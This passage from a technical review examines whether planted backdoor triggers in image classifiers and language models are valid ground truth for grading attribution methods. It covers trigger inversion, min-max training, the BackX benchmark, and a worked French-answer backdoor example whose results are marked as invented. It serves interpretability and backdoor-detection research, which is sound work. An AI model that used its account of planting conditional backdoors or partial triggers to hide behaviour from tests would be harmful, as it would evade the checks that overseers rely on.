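Researchers used trigger inversion to generate 1,000 patterns that produced the target label in ordinary backdoored models. Many of these patterns were far from the planted square and produced the label with a smaller error than the square did. For each dataset, the researchers stamped three of the patterns on images and graded the seven explanation methods again, using the synthesised pattern as the correct answer.

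On the traffic signs, LIME's average rank worsened from 1.25 to 3.00 and its average IOU fell from 0.94 to 0.32, while feature ablation's average rank improved from 2.75 to 1.33. On CIFAR-10, one of the patterns was so hard to locate that no method's IOU exceeded 0.07.

Ya and colleagues conclude that backdoor-based grading is unreliable. Their experiment shows that a method's score for one trigger may not predict its score for another, even in similar models, but it doesn't show that the original grades were wrong. The synthesised and planted triggers were in different images, and a model can respond to the square in images that contain it and to another pattern in images that contain that pattern. A map that highlights the square when it is present would still be correct.

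The shape of the patterns may also explain part of the change. If LIME hides whole regions, it will do poorly on irregular or scattered pixels whatever the model has learned. Trigger inversion may also return pixels that the model doesn't use, so scoring explanations against the recovered trigger could have the same fault as scoring them against the planted one.

### Training against unlike triggers

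To make the planted trigger a better ground truth for scoring explanations, Ya and colleagues designed a training method that discourages the model from responding to anything else. It resembles the repair in *WaNet*, which trained on perturbed warps with their true labels, but it uses a search to choose the altered triggers. Each round has two steps.

In the first step, the program looks for a pattern t′ with mask m′ that produces the target label as strongly as possible without overlapping the planted trigger's mask m by more than 5 percent. It makes this sum small:

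ℓ(f(x″), T) + μ·|m′|, with |m′ ∩ m| ≤ 0.05·|m|

Here x″ is an image stamped with the new pattern, T is the target label, ℓ is the error, and μ sets the penalty for large patterns. The program adjusts μ as it runs. If a candidate is more than twice as large as the planted trigger or much less effective, the program rejects it and tries again.

In the second step, it updates the model to make three errors small at once:

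ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x′), T) + ℓ(f(x″), y)

The first term trains the model to give a clean image x its true label y. The second trains it to give the target label to x′, the image with the planted trigger. The third trains it to give the true label to an image with the pattern that the search has just found. Researchers call this min-max training because the search makes the unwanted response as strong as it can and the update then weakens it.

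Five percent of a nine-pixel patch is less than half a pixel, so the 5 percent limit prevents the search from using even one full pixel of the planted trigger. A trigger fragment lies entirely inside the patch, so the program never generates one or trains the model to ignore it. A model that relies on only three of the nine pixels would therefore satisfy the training objective as well as one that relies on all nine.

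### What the training achieved

The table compares ordinary backdoor training with the min-max version. The researchers generated another 1,000 patterns for each model with *Neural Cleanse* and counted a pattern as effective if its error was less than 1.5 times that of the planted trigger. The Chamfer distance measures how far the pixels of one pattern are from the nearest pixels of another, so a small value means the effective patterns lie close to the planted one.

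| Measure | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, min-max | Traffic signs, ordinary | Traffic signs, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 91.73 | 78.33 | 97.57 | 93.89 |
| ASR (%) | 97.39 | 93.68 | 94.52 | 90.17 |
| Chamfer distance | 3,979 | 23 | 218 | 24 |
| Effective patterns out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 1,000 | 428 |
| Effective patterns close to the planted trigger (%) | 42.2 | 100 | 87.2 | 100 |

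The Chamfer distance on CIFAR-10 fell from 3,979 for the ordinary model to 23 for the min-max model, but the researchers used different search settings for the two. The penalty on pattern size was 0.00008 for the ordinary model and 0.09315 for the min-max model, more than a thousand times stronger. They say they chose the settings that worked best for each model. A weak penalty lets a pattern spread across the image, and the ordinary model's patterns were about three times as large. The min-max training may well have helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. Two other search programs gave similar results, again with much stronger penalties for the min-max model.

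The last row of the table also uses a low threshold. A pattern counts as close to the planted trigger if its IOU with it is above 0.3 on CIFAR-10 or above 0.18 on the traffic signs. A three-pixel fragment of the trigger has an IOU of 0.33, so it would pass on both datasets, and a two-pixel fragment has 0.22, so it would pass on the traffic signs. A score of 100 percent is therefore possible even if the model uses only a third of the patch.

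Examples from the traffic-sign model show that it still responded to partial matches after the special training. The planted square had an ASR of 90.17 percent. Three synthesised patterns with IOUs between 0.35 and 0.46 had slightly higher ASRs, between 92 and 94 percent. Four others, with IOUs between 0.11 and 0.14, reached 85 to 91 percent. If one of these four also had nine pixels, an IOU of about 0.13 would mean it shared only two with the square (2/16). Even patterns with no overlap produced the target label in nearly 60 percent of images, although Ya and colleagues count these as ineffective.

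### The missing unpoisoned model

Ya and colleagues searched only backdoored models, not unpoisoned versions of them, so we can't tell how many of the 1,000 patterns would have worked without the backdoor. This gap is especially serious for CIFAR-10, because Tao and colleagues found highly effective patches in every ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier they searched.

In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that their method treats both kinds of pattern alike and that separating them is probably impossible. They also use this to explain why clean accuracy fell by more than 13 points on CIFAR-10. Teaching a network to ignore every small pattern that forces a label is close to adversarial training (training on inputs designed to fool the network), which usually lowers accuracy. If they are right, the min-max training changed how the network handles both ordinary images and the trigger.

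They argue that the loss doesn't matter, since nobody will deploy these models and the test uses only stamped images with a high attack success rate. That would be a good answer if the question were whether the backdoor works, but people use such a benchmark to choose an attribution method for ordinary models, and a method might behave differently on a network with unusual training.

### Do the rankings carry over?

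The researchers' own results allow a partial check. The table gives each method's average rank on the traffic signs (1 is best). The first three columns of ranks are for ordinary backdoored models, and the last is for min-max models.

| Method | Original scoring | Corrected scoring | Synthesised triggers | Min-max models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
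| Grad-CAM | 6.50 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.75 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Occlusion | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.25 | 2.75 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| LIME | 6.50 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

With the corrected scoring, LIME, occlusion and feature ablation rank in the same order on the min-max models as on the ordinary models, and the same is true on CIFAR-10. The rankings therefore carry over, at least between these two kinds of model, but the special training hardly changed how the methods compare. Changing the scoring rules affected LIME's results far more than anything the researchers did about the learned trigger.

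Individual scores carry over less well. For the corner square on CIFAR-10, guided Grad-CAM's IOU was 0.207 on the ordinary model and 0.003 on the min-max model. For the same trigger on traffic signs, feature ablation's IOU rose from 0.423 on the ordinary model to 0.901 on the min-max model. Scores from a specially trained model can therefore be used to compare methods, but not to predict how much of a trigger a method will find in an ordinary model.

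Ya and colleagues cite the agreement between the min-max rankings on the two datasets as a strength. Agreement is desirable, but a benchmark that always scored coarse methods higher would also give consistent rankings. They also asked ten people to grade maps for ten traffic-sign images, and the people's ranking matched the benchmark's exactly, including the ties. This is weak support, because people can see the white square and will naturally prefer a map that highlights it, without knowing which of its pixels the model used.

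Ya and colleagues do not report the attack success rate for individual parts of the patch. If they had measured it, they could have drawn a second mask around the pixels the model needs and ranked the seven methods against both masks.

### Tracing predictions to training examples

Methods that trace a prediction back to the training data have a similar problem when the model learns a condition as well as a trigger. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses a language model with a conditional backdoor, whose trigger should work in some prompts and have no effect in others. It reports an ASR of 80.9 percent on prompts where the trigger should work, and about 94 percent accuracy on control prompts, including those where the trigger is present but should have no effect.

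The training data therefore contain harmless examples with the trigger, and a method that only looks for the trigger will select them by mistake. One method that compares the model's internal representations of examples selected them at a rate of 0.212, about twice the 0.102 expected from random selection. TracIn, a gradient-based method, selected them at a rate of only 0.001 when it used the score of the answer, and 0.029 when it used the model's error on the whole response. Removing the top 10 percent of examples chosen by the better version of TracIn and retraining cut the ASR to about 5 percent, so it had found examples that caused the behaviour.

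A plain trigger wouldn't have exposed the weakness of comparing representations. In the small-photograph test in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, a method that compares representations was among the best at ranking the poisoned examples. Each class had its own corner pattern, and the researchers relabelled every image that carried one, so looking for similar patterns worked well. The two studies use different models and data, but the contrast suggests that an attribution method can look accurate simply because the condition the model learned matches the planted trigger.

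### BackX

Yang and colleagues base their attribution benchmark, BackX, on the objection that Lin and colleagues don't guarantee that the trigger alone accounts for the changed prediction. Some backdoors also depend on the rest of the image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) compares four attacks, all with attack success rates above 99 percent. In two, including the one from *BadNets*, the backdoor information alone led to the same decision as the full image, but in the other two, including *WaNet*, the decision varied considerably without the rest of the image. An attribution map that assigns some importance to the background could be correct for the second pair, and benchmarks that use only simple patches don't test this.

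Yang and colleagues set four criteria for a trustworthy benchmark. It should leave the model unchanged, use inputs like those the model trained on, have a verifiable right answer, and use a score that responds to differences between explanations. Deleting the highlighted pixels fails the second criterion because the damaged images are unlike the training inputs.

Retraining the model on the damaged images fails the first, and it also has trouble with partly learned triggers. Cai and colleagues point out that a model needn't use all the relevant information in its training data, so a retrained model may learn what the original ignored. In the nine-pixel example, deleting the three pixels that the original model uses would leave six others that still predict the target label. The retrained model would learn those and stay accurate, so an attribution method that had correctly found the three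 pixels would look useless. A backdoor benchmark avoids this problem because it tests the original model on stamped images, which resemble some of its training data.

The third criterion is the hard one. Yang and colleagues support their right answer with an ASR close to 100 percent and a comparison with an unpoisoned model. Together, these checks can show that the trigger reliably changes the output and that it does so because of the poisoning, which partly answers their objection to Lin and colleagues.

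But neither check tests parts of the trigger separately, so a model that relies on only three pixels of a nine-pixel patch would pass both. The benchmark would then use the whole patch as the ground truth, and a map that correctly marked only those three pixels would get an IOU of just 0.33.

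## Which tests justify using a trigger as ground truth?

Like Yang and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues compared their models with unpoisoned ones before grading any explanations. They also trained on contrast examples. Their protocol nearly justifies treating the planted tokens as ground truth, and one more test set would provide most of the missing evidence.

### How Bastings and colleagues checked their tokens

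They planted three kinds of rule, using special tokens such as `#0` and `#1` that never occurred in the original data. Under the single-token rule, one token determined the label. Under the context rule, `#0` or `#1` determined it only if another special token was also present. Under the order rule, both tokens were present and the label depended on which came first. The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a rule.
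2. Add examples that follow the rule to the ordinary training data, and build a test set in which only the rule predicts the label.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the ordinary data.
4. Use the two models' accuracy on the special test set to check that only the first has learned the rule.
5. Have each attribution method rank the tokens in each test example.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

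A method's precision is the share of a rule's k tokens that it ranks in its top k. The best method depended on the model. For BERT, ranking tokens by the size of their gradients gave a precision of at least 0.87 on all nine combinations of dataset and rule, while ranking them by gradient times input never gave more than 0.59. For an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, gradient times input gave perfect precision on the single-token rule but only 0.35 on one dataset with the context rule.

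The two checks leave a gap for the rules with two tokens. Every example in the special test set for the context rule contains the context token, so a model that ignored it and read only `#0` or `#1` would still score 100 percent. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by putting one special token into some ordinary training examples without changing the label, but neither check uses such examples. A third test set of ordinary reviews with one special token each would show whether the model had learned to ignore a lone token.

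Without that test, some scores are hard to interpret. On the LSTM, gradient size had a precision between 0.50 and 0.56 for every two-token rule. The method may have missed one of two important tokens, or it may have found the only important one. Other methods reached 0.95 on some of the same models, which suggests that both tokens mattered there, but this reasoning is circular because it uses attribution methods to validate the ground truth meant to evaluate them.

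### One procedure, run on the French model

A fuller procedure adds the tests from the earlier sections. Suppose an experimenter trains a new copy of the French model and wants to use "velvet", "anchor" and "quince" as the right answer when grading attribution methods. The table gives invented results for 300 questions per test. The last column lists the results that would count against the planted words. The experimenter should write these down before running any tests.

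| Test | Added to the question | French answers, poisoned model | French answers, unpoisoned twin | What would count against the planted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | velvet anchor quince␣␣ | 297 | 0 | A low count, or similar counts in both models |
| Without the double space | velvet anchor quince | 296 | 0 | A large fall |
| Fragment | velvet | 0 | 0 | A high count |
| Fragment | anchor | 0 | 0 | A high count |
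| Fragment | quince | 3 | 0 | A high count |
| Fragment | velvet anchor | 0 | 0 | A high count |
| Fragment | anchor quince | 1 | 0 | A high count |
| Fragment | velvet quince | 294 | 0 | A high count |
| Fragment with the gap filled | velvet ladder quince | 293 | 0 | A high count |
| Moved trigger | velvet anchor quince, at the end | 291 | 0 | A large fall |
| Sham insertion | marble otter ladder␣␣ | 0 | 0 | A high count |
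| Near miss | satin anchor quince | 0 | 0 | A high count |
| Near miss | velvet anchor plum | 2 | 0 | A high count |

The attack success rate is 99 percent, the double space doesn't matter, and the trigger works at either end of the question. But "velvet quince" works as well as the whole trigger, to within chance variation, and still works when an unrelated word replaces "anchor". Since the backdoor works without "anchor", the three planted words are the wrong ground truth. Scored against them, an attribution method that correctly picked out "velvet" and "quince" would have a precision of only two thirds over its top three words, unless it ranked "anchor" third.

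Some results would restrict the use of the trigger as ground truth without ruling it out. If both the moved trigger and the sham insertion failed, the three words could still be the right answer for questions that start with them. If "VELVET ANCHOR QUINCE" also works, the trigger is less case-sensitive than planned, but the same words are responsible. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) even treats survival under such small changes as a sign that a candidate trigger is genuine.

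### How many prompts are enough?

Zero French answers in 300 prompts doesn't prove that a fragment never works. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no activations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials, the limit is about 1 percent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. A few activations raise the limit. With the three French answers to "quince", it is about 2.6 percent.

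The limit applies to the underlying activation rate, not to the number of activations in the next batch of prompts. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) warn against treating three as a reasonable maximum for the number of future events. If the true rate is 1 percent, about a third of batches of 300 prompts will contain more than three activations.

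Testing many variants makes it more likely that at least one limit is too low. To be 95 percent confident that all m limits hold, the experimenter can divide the 5 percent error rate by m, which changes each limit to about ln(m/0.05)/n. For 20 variants with no activations, that is about 6/n, so keeping the same limit takes 600 prompts per variant instead of 300, or 12,000 in total.

A search for fragments that do work has the opposite problem, since some will seem to work by chance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this in a search for unintended cues in text classifiers. A language model proposes patterns, and a statistical test, corrected for the number of patterns, selects those that predict a label. These must pass again on held-out data. A program then removes each pattern from individual examples to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten patterns found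 in one dataset, BERT relied on nine and the similar model RoBERTa on six, so a particular model may not rely on a pattern even when it is well established in the training data.

Testing more prompts can't reveal whether the model relies on a cue that all of them share, such as the double space. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a medical example, in which a model uses the patient's position instead of signs of the disease. If the position and the disease occur together in every hospital tested, the model passes every time.

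### After a failed test

The experimenter now has three options. One is to retrain the French model with contrast examples that pair "velvet quince" and the other fragments with English answers. The experimenter then has to rerun every test in the table on the new model, with new near misses.

A US government research programme on backdoors used this kind of training on a large scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers whose trigger, a coloured polygon, should change the label of only one class. The programme also put the polygon on images of other classes, keeping their true labels, and often added other polygons that should have no effect. Some triggers were meant to work only in a certain place or colour.

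Another option is to keep the model and change the right answer to "velvet quince". *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) proposes something similar for networks that classify graphs. The planted pattern was a "house", a square with a triangle on top, but the square or the triangle alone predicted the label almost as well. The paper recommends searching for the most compact pattern that predicts the label well and grading explanations against that pattern.

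This can also change how methods that recover triggers are scored. In some of Khilar's tests on models with the trigger "Pelican dossier", the method's top candidate was "hawk" or "folder", which counted as a miss. If "Pelican folder" also sets off the backdoor, then "folder" was a correct finding about the model.

The last option is to discard the model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports that the organisers of a European Space Agency competition on finding triggers in forecasting models did this when a trigger had too little effect. They also confirmed that the clean model did not react significantly to the triggers they kept. Discarding is the safest choice for a single model, but a benchmark that keeps only the successes will consist of triggers that are easy to learn exactly, which may also make them easy to explain.

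For the French model, retraining is the best choice because contrast examples are easy to make and the intended answer stays the same. Changing the intended answer makes more sense when the goal is to study the existing model, or when retraining is too expensive.

### Is the procedure circular?

The most serious objection is that these tests favour some of the methods they are meant to grade. It goes like this:

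1. The planted trigger can't serve as the right answer until somebody finds out which parts the model needs.
2. The experimenter finds this out by removing parts and watching the output.
3. Occlusion, feature ablation and LIME also remove parts and watch the output.
4. Two procedures that work in the same way tend to agree, even when both are misleading.
5. A high score for these methods may therefore reflect this similarity and not their accuracy.

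There is good evidence that similar procedures agree. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three attribution methods on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn, Marg replaces each word with BERT's guesses, and HEDGE replaces the surrounding words with a blank padding token. The paper then graded each method by altering words according to the method's scores and measuring the change in the model's output. Higher scores are better within each column.

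| Method | Graded by deletion | Graded by replacement | Graded by padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scored best when the grading altered words the same way the method did. This model had no backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a model that did.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) is a recent example of grading that isn't independent of the methods being graded. It defines the true importance of part of an input as the output with the part minus the output without it, and uses the same formula to explain many attribution methods. In its black and white images of birds, a wing or a beak is removed by setting its pixels to zero. Its versions of LIME and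 KernelSHAP (a related method) also hide regions with zeros, although the regions differ because these methods divide the image up automatically. Training on birds with missing parts makes such images familiar to the model, but it doesn't make the grading independent.

The French model's answers to "velvet quince" are facts about the model that any correct explanation has to fit, so the objection does not justify dismissing ablation results as just another opinion. Ablation methods can also score poorly when ablation sets the standard. For instance, if either "velvet" or "quince" were enough to trigger the behavior, leave-one-out would miss both words, but testing every subset would not. The risk of bias is greatest when the method and the grader remove the same parts, fill the gaps in the same way and use the same scoring formula.

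One reply is to fix the right answer before any ablation. With contrast examples, the experimenter decides that all three words should be necessary, trains the model accordingly, and uses ablation only to accept or reject the trained model. The right answer therefore can't be adjusted to match what an ablation method happens to find. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives another argument for such training, because it defines an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of changing the input and the model has been trained to handle those changes.

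This reply is the best of the three, but training on inputs with missing words may help methods that remove words. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME usually did better on BERT when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token rather than BERT's mask token. For the context rule on short film reviews, LIME's precision was 0.88 with the unknown token and 0.62 with the mask. They suggest this is because fine-tuning had exposed BERT to the unknown token but not the mask. An ablation method could therefore do well on a contrast-trained model and worse on an ordinary one.

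Whole-trigger tests allow for a model that relies on only part of the trigger, because they don't score pixels individually. The stamped and clean images differ only inside the mask, so a grader can measure how much of an attribution map's total score falls there. The test doesn't penalize a map for marking only three of a trigger's nine pixels, but it doesn't show whether the model uses those three. It also assumes that the backdoor doesn't depend on the rest of the image.

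In BackX, Yang and colleagues use a related test, replacing the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with those from the clean image and checking whether the target label disappears. They excluded LIME, SHAP and occlusion from the comparison because they considered them unreliable and computationally demanding, so their results can't show whether this test favours ablation methods.

A third reply is to look for agreement with the model's activations. If copying the activations at "velvet" and "quince" into a clean run produces French, and copying those at "anchor" adds nothing, this supports the ablation result with a different method. But the evidence has to come from interventions. *LLM Forensics* warns that a feature in a late layer can receive a high attribution score because it helps produce French words, even when changing it doesn't control the backdoor. Xie and Al-Moubayed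 (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, likewise argue that agreement between attributions can't replace a causal test.

Ground truth based on activations also favors some attribution methods. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) presents a method that finds the attention heads that respond to a cue and uses them to score each word. If attention heads also determined the right answer, this method would have the same advantage that occlusion has when ablation determines it. Activations are therefore most useful as a second check on an answer that the experimenter fixed in advance.

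The objection is strongest when the experimenter changes the right answer after seeing the ablation results. Then it would help to repeat the ablation with a different filler and to rank the ablation methods separately from the others. If the top-ranked method changes with the filler, as it did for Ju and colleagues, the benchmark can't establish which method is best.

### Models with no single correct region

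Some models pass every test of whether the backdoor is real but still have no unique region that an explanation should highlight. If either "velvet" or "quince" is enough to activate the backdoor, an explanation could reasonably highlight "velvet", "quince" or both. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) points out that comparing an explanation with only one of several correct answers can make it look worse than it is.

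A fairer score compares the explanation M with every acceptable answer A and keeps the best result:

score(M) = the largest value of IOU(M, A)

For the model that responds to either word, the acceptable answers are "velvet", "quince" and the pair.

| Words highlighted | IOU with the pair only | Best IOU with any acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| velvet | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| quince | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| velvet, quince | 1.00 | 1.00 |
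| velvet, anchor | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| anchor | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accepting more answers also makes it easier to score well by luck. In a prompt of twelve words, highlighting one word at random would earn a perfect score one time in six. The benchmark should therefore also report the average score of random maps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that even established tests based on altering the image often do not reliably distinguish valid attribution maps from random ones.

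Other triggers aren't in any particular place. Some that Reese and colleagues describe change the colour of the whole image, like a photo filter. Wen and colleagues trained a model to respond to the length of its input. When they applied an attribution method, the highest scores fell around and after the token at which the text became long enough. These scores are a useful hint, but the same tokens would have had no special effect in a shorter text. Wen and colleagues used the scores only to choose which experiments to run next.

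For such models, grading predictions is fairer than grading regions. An explanation that identifies length as the cause implies that adding neutral words will set off the backdoor and that replacing words without changing the length won't. The grader can test both predictions and count how many are correct. A method that can only score tokens can't express a rule about length, so the benchmark should list it as not applicable instead of giving it a zero.

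The same applies when the cause is something missing from the input. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network that outputs one class by default and the other only when it finds a certain pattern. No part of the input is responsible for the default answer, so an explanation has nothing to highlight. Xie and Al-Moubayed found a related weakness in tests with pairs of nearly identical texts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution methods scored 0.792 at locating sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but only 0.520 when the researchers had deleted it.
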